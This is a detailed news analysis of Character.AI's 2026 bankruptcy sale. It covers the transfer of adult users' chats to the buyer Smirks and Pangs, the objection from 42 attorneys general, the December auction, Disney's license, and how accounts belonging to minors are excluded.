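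When the company filed for bankruptcy, the chats became part of the estate. Little changed in practice, since the same company kept running the servers under the same policy. The more immediate danger was losing the chats. Rijo reports that the company's plan to pay key suppliers, capped at $2.5 million, covered the cloud and safety vendors whose loss could have wiped out the data. Ruth can still export her chats or delete her account, but she has to know there is a reason to.

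If Ruth does nothing and the judge signs the order the buyer wants, the chats stay with the estate until closing. Smirks and Pangs then takes control of them without anyone having to ask Ruth anything, and the company's statements about consent expire at the same time.

Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the contract does not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections and does not limit how the buyer uses users' information or passes it on. In Duncan's announcement, Oregon's attorney general objected to the same omissions.

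Ruth might still be able to use consumer protection law to hold the buyer to the old policy. Regulators have long treated it as deceptive for a company to collect data under one promise and then apply looser terms to the same data without asking. Smirks and Pangs could reply that it never promised Ruth anything and that the judge imposed no duties it had not accepted. That argument would be weaker if the company kept the brand and left her account open, because she would have no reason to think she was dealing with a different company.

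The buyer may also find it difficult to take the license without the promises. The permission to train on Ruth's chats comes from the terms of service, so the buyer would probably need to take over that agreement to rely on it. In bankruptcy, whoever takes over a contract generally takes on its obligations along with its benefits. But the terms of service place few obligations on the company, and whether taking them over would also bind the buyer to the privacy policy would depend on how the two documents refer to each other.

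If hackers steal the chats in 2027 because Smirks and Pangs secured them badly, Ruth can bring a claim against the company. If she comes to believe that year that the therapist character harmed her in 2024, under the order she must claim against whatever remains of the estate, and the deadline for claims may well have passed. If Octave Advisors, the investment firm behind the buyer, sells Smirks and Pangs itself, a new owner will control her chats without any transfer of data, since the same company will still own them.

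Deleting her account before the sale closes is the only step Ruth can take on her own that should keep her chats from the buyer. Deletion would not remove what AI models had already learned from them, and the models are part of the sale.

### What has changed since November 16

Both sides reserved the right to amend the contract, and the auction on December 1 changed at least the price. The News International reported the post-auction cash figure, and the company announced the other new terms.

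| Term | Template, November 5 | Contract, November 16 | After the auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Blank | $10 million in cash, plus certain liabilities | Over $32 million in total, including $24.7 million in cash |
| Closing | Exit date of December 17 | Deadline of December 31 | Expected about December 31 |
| Accounts of under-18s | List of assets blank | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Seller's statements on consent and age checks | None | Included, but expire at closing | No change announced |
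| Buyer's privacy duties after closing | None | None | No contractual duty announced |

At least $7.3 million of the new price is therefore not cash. The company calls this part "other valuable consideration" and did not itemize it in the announcement. Assumed liabilities are the most likely explanation, since they were already part of the November offer.

The announced changes do little for adults like Ruth. Her chats are still in the sale, and the company has not announced any change to the wording the buyer wants from the judge. The company did say that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the app. If the buyer later loosened those standards, a state could quote that statement against it, but Ruth would be in a much stronger position if the sale order included the same commitment.

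## The objection of 42 attorneys general and the court's first response

On November 20, 2026, six days after Character Technologies chose Smirks and Pangs as its opening bidder, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked Judge Shannon to reject the deal. Before the auction, the judge addressed one part of their objection by approving Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that it name the investor behind it. As of December 6, the judge had not ruled on their main argument, that the law forbids this sale of users' chats.

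### One objection with two dates

The Illinois Attorney General announced on November 24 that the coalition had filed "on Monday", November 23. Jones lists the objection as number 219 on the court docket and dates it to Friday, November 20. Both link to the same document, whose file number on the website for court papers contains the digits 112126, apparently an upload date of November 21. So the states filed one objection to the sale of the chats on Friday and began publicizing it on Monday.

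They filed a separate objection to the Disney license in November, which may be why some accounts seem to describe two filings against the same sale.

The deadline for opposing Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse had been November 18. The states may have had more time, since parties in bankruptcy cases often agree to extend each other's deadlines.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the coalition at 42 offices, and the Illinois announcement lists the same number of signatories. Bot Mutiny noticed that Attorney General Rob Bonta mentioned 45 in the California release, which looks like a slip. Nine states did not join: Alabama, Arizona, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Mexico, Texas and Wyoming.

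### What the states asked for

The states asked the judge to deny the proposed sale terms, reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder and refuse its $350,000 break-up fee. If the judge did allow a sale, they argued, it should exclude children's chats and "other sensitive data" and include protections for users. According to Jones, they also wanted to exclude the AI models trained on that data.

The attorneys general therefore opposed this contract, not every possible sale of the app, though some sounded more absolute in public. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said in Duncan's announcement, "No court should sign off on that", while Maryland's Anthony Brown, whom Giella quotes, wanted the court "to change the terms of this auction". North Carolina's Jeff Jackson asked the court to block the sale of children's data "while we work through the legal steps necessary to protect this data".

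The fallback would be harder to carry out than it seems. The company can find accounts registered to minors by checking one field in a database, but no field marks an adult's chat as sensitive. A user may mention a miscarriage or a debt in the middle of a year-long fantasy role-play. To remove such passages, the company would have to search every conversation, probably with an AI model, and accept many mistakes. If the judge took "other sensitive data" seriously, the simplest way to comply might be to leave out most long conversations.

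The request to reject the lead bidder also concerned the terms of its contract. A stalking horse's contract becomes the starting point for the auction, and rivals usually submit marked-up versions of it. If that contract has no privacy duties, a rival that offers some takes on a burden the lead bidder doesn't have, and it can expect little credit for this unless the company decides to value it.

The states had some legal support for their objection to the break-up fee. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware held in 1999 that a bankrupt company may pay such a fee only if it is necessary to preserve the value of the estate. Character Technologies could answer that it had spent a year looking for a buyer and needed to secure the one it had.

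### The buyer's missing duties

The states' main complaint about the contract was that it would not oblige the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to opt out or delete data. The company replied publicly on December 2. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* described Smirks and Pangs as committed to the app's existing privacy standards, which is a statement of intent rather than the obligation the states said was missing. In October the company had told users that its privacy practices were "unchanged", but that statement could cover only its own practices, not a buyer's.

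The states somewhat overstated the problem, though, because a buyer can have duties that its contract doesn't mention. About twenty states have general privacy laws that let residents ask a company to delete their data, and a new owner with millions of accounts would presumably fall under most of them. In California, a buyer that takes over a business in bankruptcy must also respect the opt-outs that customers gave the previous owner. A user in a state without such a law has much less to rely on, so a duty in the contract or the sale order would make a real difference to them.

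The states also warned that nothing in the deal would stop the buyer from selling the data, or from quietly transferring it to an affiliate or a later buyer of the business. The company replied that Smirks and Pangs wanted to run the app, not trade in data.

That may be true on the day of closing, but it doesn't settle what happens in 2029. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs belongs to a venture fund. Venture funds have to return money to their investors, usually by selling what they bought, so a later change of owner is expected if the investment goes well. If it goes badly, the chats may be among the few things left that anyone would pay for. The states' worry about resale therefore seems well founded even if the buyer is sincere about its plans.

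### What the company told bidders

According to the states, Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not shared with the court, the states or users. The company did not address this in its December 2 announcement.

Sellers routinely show bidders confidential material, and a bidder who learned nothing about the lawsuits would offer less or stay away. Some of the information was probably attached to the contract, since sellers usually qualify statements like those about users' consents with a private list of exceptions. A buyer would expect that list to include any group of users whose consent Character Technologies knew was doubtful.

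The complaint is stronger than it first looks because the judge has to consider the "facts, circumstances, and conditions" of a sale of personal data, and only the company and the bidders may have seen the facts that matter most. The company could fix this by filing the material under seal and giving copies to the privacy ombudsman and the states, which would keep it from competitors and from lawyers looking for clients.

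### The promise not to sell

The states quoted Character.AI's privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Bonta paraphrased this as a promise that users' data "would not be sold" and called the company's conduct illegal under federal and California law.

The states tried to show under Section 363 both that the policy prohibited the transfer and that the transfer would break other laws. In the filing, which Hong quotes, they argued that state law "bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information", particularly chats that users wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data.

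Smirks and Pangs is paying money and receiving personal information, and most users would call that a sale. The company has a better argument in its policy's "Business Transfers" clause, which it had also relied on since October. Courts generally let a specific clause prevail over a general one, and that clause deals specifically with a sale of the business. The states can respond that courts also tend to read unclear terms against the company that wrote them.

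California's privacy law helps the company more than Bonta implied. Under the state's Consumer Privacy Act, transferring data in a bankruptcy deal is not a "sale" if the buyer takes control of the business and continues to use the data in line with the act. The phrase "monetary consideration" is close to the law's wording, so the company's lawyers probably wrote the sentence with the legal definition in mind. But the law also requires a new owner to notify people before using their data in ways materially inconsistent with what they were told when the company collected it, and this requirement would apply to Smirks and Pangs even if its contract set no limits.

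The deception argument looks stronger. The test in consumer protection law is generally what a reasonable customer would have understood, and few people who read "we do not sell personal information" would think of an exception for bankruptcy. But the states would have to address the qualifying words, which Bonta's paraphrase leaves out. They would also have to show that the sentence was in force on October 12, and the Illinois announcement gives no date for the policy it quotes.

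### Children's data and the chatbot laws of January 1

Under federal law, a company needs a parent's verified permission before it shares personal information about a child under 13. The states cited this rule, and Jones notes that Kentucky had already accused Character.AI of failing to get such permission. The rule does not cover teenagers, who presumably hold most of the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, since the app's minimum age in the United States is 13. To protect teenagers, the states have to rely on their own laws.

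The company made a real concession only on this subject. On December 2, it announced that it would exclude all under-18 accounts, including those of teenagers, which goes beyond what the federal rule requires. The exclusion also removed the most damaging fact from the states' case five days before the scheduled hearing.

The states' last legal argument was that "the platform itself cannot be transferred" without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require. Bot Mutiny reports that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on January 1, 2027. Character.AI expects to close the sale around December 31, so the new owner might have a single day before those laws apply.

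This argument is a fairly weak reason to reject the sale. A law about running a chatbot applies to whoever runs it, and selling one does not break that law. If Smirks and Pangs fails to comply in January, the four states can act against it then.

The objection is much stronger as a question about whether the buyer is ready. Only about twenty employees remain, and the states pointed out that the contract requires Smirks and Pangs to hire only one of them, the company's top lawyer. The buyer may well intend to keep the others, but somebody has to maintain the age checks and the safeguards for users in crisis on New Year's Day, and a judge could reasonably ask who will do it. The company's answer so far is a statement from its chief executive, Colin Adams, that the new owner "is committed to upholding those standards".

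The states also claimed that the chatbot service "appears to violate" their laws against unfair and deceptive practices. If they're right, the buyer could not lawfully continue the business without changes. The word "appears" is apt because most of the states had investigated the company but had not sued it.

### The Consumer Federation of America's letter

Before the states filed, the Consumer Federation of America, which represents nearly 250 organizations, had already sent the judge a four-page letter dated November 12. The clerk docketed it on November 16 as No. 176. Rijo reports that Ben Winters, the federation's director of AI and privacy, signed it alone and wrote it two days before the company named its $10 million bidder.

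Winters said chat logs differ from other customer records because people talk to a chatbot for a long time and in an "unguarded manner". The logs may therefore contain their political beliefs, sexual orientation, medical conditions or trouble at work, much of which they would never put on a social media profile. The company also holds voice recordings, photos and videos that users uploaded. Winters feared abuse by "data brokers, advertising tech companies, and surveillance contractors". Winters also said that users' chats are built into the company's AI models, and that courts or regulators might order those models destroyed.

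The letter was not a formal objection, did not request a specific order and did not cite any section of the Bankruptcy Code, so the company did not have to answer it and the judge did not have to rule on it. It was more useful as evidence because the federation enclosed the results of its own tests of the app's therapist characters.

The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was a subsidiary of an investment firm, not one of the businesses Winters had named. But it would also get Character.AI's advertising accounts and be free to deal with data brokers, so the disclosure only partly addresses the concern raised in the letter.

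### The case for postponing the sale

Jones made the most direct call for delay, on the day the bids were due. He argued that the court should pause the sale of the data and the AI models until it could establish how the company had built the models and whether anyone should be allowed to buy them. The company says it trains its models on users' interactions. If it had no right to some of those conversations, a quick sale would pass the benefit of them to a new owner before anyone had checked.

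A check could be fairly quick. According to the states' filings, the company told its proposed buyer that it kept records identifying, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Jones wanted someone to review those records thoroughly. An expert could learn a lot from them in a few weeks if they are as complete as the company told the buyer, and any gaps would also be worth knowing about before closing.

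A delay would also help because a transfer of data is hard to reverse. Once a company has copied an archive, trained models on it and shared parts of it with contractors, nobody can be sure of getting all of it back.

But the company was running out of money. Faisal reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. At that rate, a two-month delay would cost $16 million to $18 million, more than the original Smirks and Pangs bid. The actual cost is probably much lower now that most of the staff work for Disney, but a company whose only income is its app can't wait indefinitely. Users would gain little from a delay if the company could no longer pay the people who keep their chats secure. Jones accepted that the court would want to sell before the assets lost value.

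A narrower pause would avoid much of this cost. The app could be sold on schedule while the estate kept the chats, or the buyer could receive them on condition that it only showed them to the users who wrote them. Jackson's request to hold back children's data fits this approach, and the company's later exclusion of under-18 accounts partly meets it. The company has offered nothing similar for adults. It says their chats must move with the app so that they can use them "without interruption", which is a good argument for giving the buyer access to the chats but not for letting it train on them immediately.

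Jones also wanted European data protection authorities to examine any transfer of data or models covered by European law. Nobody in the coalition represents users outside the United States, although the company counts about 163 million users worldwide and 21.6 million US accounts. A condition in the sale order could protect all users, but only if the judge writes it broadly enough.

### The disclosure of Octave Advisors

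Before the auction, the judge had to decide whether Smirks and Pangs could be the stalking horse. Character.AI had named the bidder on November 14 but not the people behind it. The states objected that the contract identified no parent company or investors and allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn.

They also found it odd that the only employee the buyer had to hire was the company's top lawyer, when the company had told the court that the bidder had no ties to it. A future job doesn't contradict that statement because it is not an existing tie, and a buyer taking on an app with this legal history has an obvious use for the person who knows it best. Still, a lawyer with a guaranteed job at one bidder may have a reason to prefer that bidder. A judge who approves a bankruptcy sale usually also finds that the buyer acted in good faith, which makes the sale much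 harder to undo on appeal, but that finding is difficult to make about an unknown investor.

On November 19, the company asked the court for permission to keep the name of the bidder's financial sponsor confidential. Hong reports that the company called the name "commercially sensitive" and said publishing it could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI. Bankruptcy courts can protect confidential commercial information, but the company's argument was weak. Anyone could see that the sponsor's strategy included buying a chatbot app, and users had a stronger interest in knowing who would hold their conversations than competitors had in knowing who was bidding.

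The U.S. Trustee and the privacy ombudsman, Lucy L. Thomson, also objected to the designation of the anonymous buyer. The Trustee had appointed Thomson on November 18, so the objection was one of her first steps in the case. The appointment notice spells her name "Thomson", though Oregon's announcement uses "Thompson".

The company relented within five days of its request. It named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on November 24, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Harrison Dupré reports that disclosure was a condition of the approval. Giella adds that the Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the designation. Doing so did not require them to take a position on the sale itself, and Thomson had yet to advise on the chats.

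Several later accounts did not reflect the disclosure. North Carolina's release of November 30 still described the bidder's ownership and financing as undisclosed, and Bot Mutiny relayed a TechCrunch report of December 1 that called the bidder anonymous. On December 3, Dent (2026) still wrote of a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The objection was accurate when the states filed it, but people seem to have kept repeating its description of the bidder after November 24.

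Faisal has since identified the direct owner as Octave Fund I, the venture fund that Octave Advisors manages. The states now know whom to investigate and, if necessary, sue. Their question about foreign investors remains partly open because they still don't know whose money is in the fund.

With the ruling, the states failed to remove Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder. Their challenge to the break-up fee mattered much less a week later, when Smirks and Pangs won the auction. The judge left their objection to the sale itself, including their demands for limits on what the buyer can do with adults' chats, for the hearing on December 7 and 8.

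## The auction and its winners

At least two bidders competed for the app on December 1, 2026. Smirks and Pangs, which had opened at $10 million, won with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, ahead of Immersive Holdings LLC. Disney won the technology license at its opening price. The proceeds go to the estate, so people whose chats are in the sale get no share for having written them.

### The bids

The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* scheduled the auction for 10 a.m. Eastern, in person or by video. Faisal says it finished on December 2, though that may be the day the company announced the results. The company's announcement gives no price for Immersive, the runner-up, so the figure below comes from Faisal.

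| Bidder | Bidding for | Opening offer | Final offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs | App, brand, AI models, user accounts and chats | $10 million in cash, plus certain liabilities | $24.7 million in cash, over $32 million in total | Winner |
| Immersive Holdings | The same assets | Not announced | $22.5 million, plus a non-cash part | Backup bidder |
| Disney | Technology license and certain claims | $20 million | $20 million | Winner |

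The winner of a rising auction only has to outbid the last rival, so $24.7 million is a better measure of Immersive's limit than of the most Smirks and Pangs would have paid. The price also shows that the November offer was low, as stalking horse offers often are.

The cash price rose by $14.7 million, to about two and a half times the opening offer of $10 million. The headline jump from $10 million to $32 million exaggerates the increase because it compares the cash alone in the November offer with the value of the whole final package. The November offer also included liabilities that nobody had valued.

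The company has not itemized the $7.3 million or more in non-cash value, but overdue bills on contracts the buyer takes over are probably a large part of it. The buyer was due to take 55 contracts in November, and The News International now reports 58, mostly for servers and AI infrastructure. A stalking horse can often count its break-up fee towards its bid, but that would explain only $350,000 here. The rest could be other debts or something less tangible, such as a promise to drop claims against the estate.

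The company also has not said who owns Immersive or what Immersive offered to do with users' data. The company's promise to leave out under-18 accounts covers only the transaction with Smirks and Pangs. Immersive may have agreed to the same exclusion, but that isn't in the announcement. If Immersive becomes the buyer, the judge would have good reason to ask about its owners and data terms before letting the sale close.

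The backup bid also gives a rough idea of how much a strict privacy condition could cost creditors. If the judge imposed one and Smirks and Pangs withdrew, the estate could still sell to Immersive for about 9 percent less in cash, a difference of $2.2 million. This assumes that Immersive would accept the condition and that the non-cash parts of the two bids are similar. Without a second bidder, imposing the condition would have put the entire sale price at risk.

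### Disney's license and the "claims"

Disney's price did not change, which suggests that nobody made a qualifying offer above the $21.7 million minimum. That is consistent with the states' warning in October that the bidding rules would shut out worthwhile bids. It is also consistent with few companies wanting the code without the engineers, most of whom had already gone to Disney.

Disney's perpetual license is non-exclusive, so both deals can cover the company's nine patents. Smirks and Pangs would presumably own them, and Disney would be allowed to use them.

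Disney's license covers training code but not finished models or the archive. Training code, the instructions for building a model, contains no conversations, but a finished model may have learned from users' chats and can sometimes reproduce pieces of them. Excluding both the models and the archive keeps the chats from reaching Disney through either one.

Disney is also buying "certain Company claims", which are the company's own rights against others, such as a right to sue a supplier for breach of contract. In bankruptcy, "claim" usually means a creditor's right to be paid by the bankrupt company. The company's own claims belong to the estate, which can sell them as it would a patent. The buyer can then sue, settle or drop the matter.

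The announcement does not list the claims, but the most likely ones are against Disney itself. Bankruptcy law lets an estate challenge some deals from the two years before the filing if the company was insolvent and got too little in return. Disney signed its agreement 24 days before the filing and hired 66 employees without paying the company for them. A creditor might have argued that Disney had taken most of the business for the price of a software license. If Disney owns the right to bring that case, nobody will bring it. The order Disney wants from the judge also contains "releases", according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, which would normally prevent such a case too.

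Users' own rights to sue Character Technologies are not part of this purchase, because the company does not own them.

### The price per account

The $24.7 million in cash comes to about $1.18 for each of the 21 million US accounts, or about $1.31 if the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors are excluded. With Kentucky's more exact count of 21.6 million, the figures are about $1.14 and $1.27. If the buyer gets all of the company's 163 million users worldwide, the cash comes to about 15 cents per user.

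None of these figures is a price for the data alone, because the same money also buys the app, the brand, the models, the patents and the advertising accounts, and no public bid separates them. The price per account goes up when the buyer gets fewer accounts, but only because the calculation holds the total price fixed.

Valuing the chats would require a second bid for the same business without them. Even then, the difference between the bids would include more than the value of the data. Someone who has spent a year on a story with one character may leave if the story disappears, so a buyer would pay less for an app without chat histories even if it never intended to analyze them.

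The minors' accounts allow a crude version of that comparison. The November contract included them and the final deal does not, yet the cash price more than doubled, so they can hardly have been what buyers mainly wanted. Some may even have had negative value, because a buyer that acquires a child's chats also takes on legal duties and scrutiny from 42 attorneys general. But the accounts may still have been worth something, since the rival bid could have raised the price by more than excluding them lowered it.

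The company's finances are a better explanation for the low price. Bot Mutiny cites figures that the news site 404 Media took from a declaration by Colin Adams, the chief executive. Total monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, and monthly subscription revenue never exceeded $2.8 million. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, which is more than its peak monthly revenue. The winning cash bid was less than five months of revenue at that peak. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

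A buyer prices chats by what it expects to earn from them, which may be far less than the harm a leak would do to the person who wrote them. Leaking a conversation about an affair or an eating disorder could do that person much more than $1.31 worth of harm.

### Who gets the money

Disney paid part of its $20 million in advance and still owes $12.5 million. That balance and the cash from Smirks and Pangs should bring the estate $37.2 million in new money. If both opening bidders complete their purchases, the estate also avoids two break-up fees totaling $1.05 million.

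*Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy. At the August rate of loss, $8 million to $9 million a month, that would have lasted about seven months. This weakens the argument that the sale had to happen before the end of the year, although bankruptcy adds heavy legal costs and the company could not count on keeping its users or its remaining staff.

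By a rough calculation, between $73 million and $76 million might be left for creditors before the bill for lawyers and bankers. The sale money and the opening balance total $96.6 million, and losses would use up $21 million to $24 million of that if they continued at the August rate until December 31. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. That may be the bottom of a range, since companies tick a band on the standard bankruptcy petition instead of giving an exact sum.

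Based on those numbers, creditors could recover much of what they are owed, which is unusual for a failed startup. The main uncertainty is how much the lawsuits will add to the debts.

The law sets the order of payment. Lenders with collateral are paid from that collateral, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy, including professionals' fees, and then some taxes and unpaid wages. Ordinary unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims, and shareholders get anything left. After the sales close, creditors usually still have to wait until a court approves a plan or, if the case turns into a liquidation, a trustee distributes the money.

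Families suing over harm to a child are generally unsecured creditors, in the same group as an unpaid software supplier. The bankruptcy automatically pauses their lawsuits against the company, and they have to file a claim with the estate. The early court papers that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the company would treat these cases. Federal law lets people with injury and wrongful death claims go to trial in an ordinary federal court, so valuing the claims could take a long time. The estate may have to hold money back in the meantime.

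Some families may not depend entirely on the sale money, because insurance may cover their claims. Rijo found that the company's main bank account receives reimbursements from insurers for "certain legal settlements". The sale also does not by itself protect other defendants, such as Google, which families had sued alongside Character.AI.

Pennsylvania and Kentucky can generally continue their cases and ask for orders against the company, because the pause on lawsuits has an exception for governments enforcing their laws. To collect money, though, they have to go through the bankruptcy process like the other creditors. An order about how to run the app would also be of limited use once the company has sold it.

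The families benefit from a higher price, but they may not need the chats to be sold on the buyer's terms. If the estate can pay most of its debts anyway, a privacy condition that cost a few million dollars would hurt them less than in a bankruptcy with almost nothing to distribute.

### What the buyer plans to do

Apart from the promise to keep the app running, the buyer's plans are mostly unknown. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* doesn't name anyone who will manage the app or give a figure for future investment.

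The buyer, a new company owned by Octave's venture fund, has no track record. Rijo reports that Kai McPheeters signed the November contract as "Authorized Signatory", a title that shows little beyond the power to sign. Copies of legal notices under the contract go to Cooley, a large law firm. A good law firm can get a deal through court, but Cooley's involvement doesn't show that the buyer can moderate a chatbot.

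The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will need qualified staff. According to Rijo, Character.AI had 18 employees left when it filed for bankruptcy, six of them on the safety team, and expected only eight of the 18 to stay through the case. Smirks and Pangs could hire former employees or bring in a contractor, but it has little time before the planned closing.

The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* mentions a "Transition Services Agreement" between Disney and Character Technologies, signed on September 18. Such agreements keep staff or systems available during a handover. Most of the engineers now work for Disney, so Disney may be the one providing this help. Some Disney employees might then need access to systems that hold the chats, even though Disney is not buying them. The judge could ask how long that access lasts and whether the agreement covers the new owner.

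The harder problem for the buyer is the cost of running the app. Payroll averaged about $2.5 million a month from January to August, so losing three quarters of the staff might save nearly $2 million a month. Subtracting that from the August losses leaves a loss of $6 million to $7 million a month, less whatever the old company was spending on lawyers. At that rate, the new owner would lose as much in about four months as it paid in cash for the app.

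Adams said the company had already cut costs by renting cheaper chips and by adapting open-weight models instead of building its own. A small team can keep doing that. Using open-weight models also makes the chats more valuable to the buyer, because competitors can download the same models but not the conversations that could be used to adapt them.

Even at its historic peak, revenue would cover only about three quarters of this year's average computing bill. Smirks and Pangs will therefore have to make the app much cheaper to run, charge users more or earn more from advertising, which the company introduced in mid-2025. Advertising should worry users most, because people tell a chatbot about their debts and their loneliness, and some advertisers would pay for that information. The November contract did not stop the buyer from using chats for this purpose.

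## What happens to adults' chats, minors' chats and the AI models

If Judge Shannon approves the sale on the terms the company has announced, adults' accounts and chats will go to Smirks and Pangs around December 31, 2026. Accounts that Character Technologies recognizes as belonging to under-18s will stay with the estate. The AI models will go to the buyer along with whatever they learned from either group. As of December 6, the company had not announced plans to delete anything.

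Most of this comes from the company's short announcement of December 2. A revised contract or a proposed sale order on the court docket may be more specific.

### Adults' accounts and chats

The company defends moving adults' chats by saying the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that user information is moving with the platform so that people can still reach their accounts, characters and old conversations.

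This is probably a fair description of the buyer, since a data broker would have little use for a chatbot's brand or for dozens of contracts with server companies. But a data broker who had signed the same contract could act like a data broker without breaching it, because the contract of November 16 puts no limits on use, training, advertising, resale or retention. The company announced no such limits after the auction.

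The states complained that the contract does not bind the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, to Character.AI's privacy policy. Even if it did, the buyer could still train AI on adults' chats. According to Terms.Law, a website that summarizes companies' terms, the July 2026 version of the policy lists chats among the content the company collects and AI training among its uses, and it does not give all users a way to opt out.

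The policy would not prevent a resale of the whole business either. If Smirks and Pangs took over the policy, it could rely on the "Business Transfers" clause when its investors wanted to sell. A condition that explicitly covered training and resale would protect adults much better than a general promise to keep the existing policy.

Continued access is a good reason to transfer the chats of people who still use the app, but a weaker reason to transfer everyone else's. Even by the states' estimate, only about one in eight of the company's 163 million users opens the app in a given month. Some of the others will come back, but many probably forgot about their accounts years ago. The buyer could receive dormant accounts locked and unlock each one only when its owner logs in. The company did not mention such an arrangement in its announcement, so dormant accounts will apparently move on the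 same terms as active ones.

### Which accounts count as under 18

The company promised that "no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data" would go to Smirks and Pangs. It did not explain how it would decide who is under 18, or on what date.

Character.AI has at least two ways to tell whether a user is a minor: the birth date entered at sign-up and an age-checking system it introduced in November 2025, when it stopped minors from holding open-ended chats. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, the system first analyzes account data and puts users it predicts to be under 18 straight into the restricted version of the app, where they stay unless they prove their age. Users who appear to be adults don't have to do anything. Someone flagged as a possible minor can dispute this by submitting a selfie. If the selfie doesn't settle the matter, Persona, an outside verification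 company, asks for an identity document, which Character.AI says it never sees.

The exclusion would cover more children if the company used both these predictions and declared ages, since the system has presumably identified some children who entered a false birth year.

The system also misses some children. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chat restriction works only on users who report being under 18, and that children evade it "by entering in a fake birthdate". Kentucky filed the complaint on January 8, about six weeks after the restriction took effect, when the company may still have been extending the checks to more users. The system may have improved since, but many of the archived chats are older than the system. Harrison Dupré calls it well known that a huge number of the app's users were underage, which is hard to reconcile with only one in ten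 users being registered as minors.

The deal is supposed to exclude minors' accounts, but some of the about 19.5 million US accounts registered to adults may belong to minors. If even one in twenty does, Smirks and Pangs would receive nearly a million minors' accounts.

The gap may be wider outside the United States. In November 2025, users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said online that they had seen no age checks, and PiunikaWeb reported that the rollout was limited to the United States. Unless the company has extended the system since then, it has only a declared birth date for most of its users.

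The company promised to hold back the accounts of "under-18 users", which most naturally means people who are under 18 now. On that reading, a 19-year-old's account goes to the buyer with everything she wrote at 15. The app opened in September 2022, so anyone who was 14 or older then is now at least 18. The states object to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors, whatever their age today, so the company's promise does not fully meet their objection. If the states' count of 2.1 million minors' accounts uses ages at sign-up, it also includes people who have since turned 18, and the company may hold back fewer US accounts than that.

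| User at closing | How the company probably classifies the account | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Age 15, gave a true birth date | Minor | Stays behind |
| Age 15, claimed to be 20, flagged by the age system | Minor, if predictions count | Probably stays behind |
| Age 15, claimed to be 20, never flagged | Adult | Goes to the buyer |
| Age 19, wrote most chats at 15 | Adult | Goes to the buyer, old chats included |
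| Age 30, wrongly flagged, never proved their age | Minor, if predictions count | Probably stays behind |

The case of the 19-year-old is the easiest to fix. If the user gave their true birth date, the company can compare it with the date of each message and hold back whatever they wrote before turning 18. Some users would lose the beginning of a long story, but the company could offer them a copy.

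Minors who gave a false age are harder to identify. The best evidence of their real age is often in their chats, for example when a user registered as 22 mentions a ninth-grade math test. Character.AI has used that kind of evidence before. A news report from October 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, describes its plan to detect minors from their conversations, their behavior on the platform and linked social media accounts. The company could run the same analysis on the whole archive before closing, including accounts that nobody has opened since 2023. It did not say in the announcement whether it had done so. A strict setting would also misclassify many adults who write like teenagers, and they would lose accounts they want to keep.

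A buyer that receives such accounts can't safely ignore signs that the users are minors. Colorado amended its privacy law in 2024 to give platforms extra duties towards users they know are under 18 or whose age they "willfully disregard". *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a report published by Georgetown Law, examined what that standard could mean for Character.AI, Roblox and TikTok. It identified five practices through which platforms like these can learn a user's age, including sign-up questions and age-related data in network traffic. If Smirks and Pangs analyzed chats closely enough to target advertising, it would struggle to argue that it had missed signs that some users were in middle school.

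"Associated data" is also vague. It presumably covers a minor's chats, profile and risk scores. It may not cover a character that a 15-year-old created and published, which thousands of adults may now be talking to. In a policy clause quoted by ConductAtlas, the company reserves the right to keep a shared character active even after its creator deletes their account. Adults will expect to keep talking to their characters after the sale, so the buyer will probably also receive those made by minors, possibly with personal details the minors wrote into the descriptions.

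### The data left behind

The company promised not to transfer under-18 accounts to Smirks and Pangs, but it did not promise to delete them. The estate owns them now and will still own them after closing unless the judge orders otherwise. The estate could propose selling them to someone else, but the judge would have to approve the sale, and a buyer seems unlikely with 42 attorneys general watching.

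Minors will probably lose access to their old chats. When the company ended open-ended conversations for under-18s in 2025, it planned to let them keep reading earlier ones. After the sale, the estate will have the chats but no app to show them in. The company did not mention any plan to give minors copies.

Keeping the data would be risky because the estate would hold some of the most sensitive records in the case while losing its staff and its reason to maintain secure servers. Federal rules on children's privacy also forbid companies from indefinitely keeping data about children under 13, which is an argument for deleting at least the youngest users' accounts soon.

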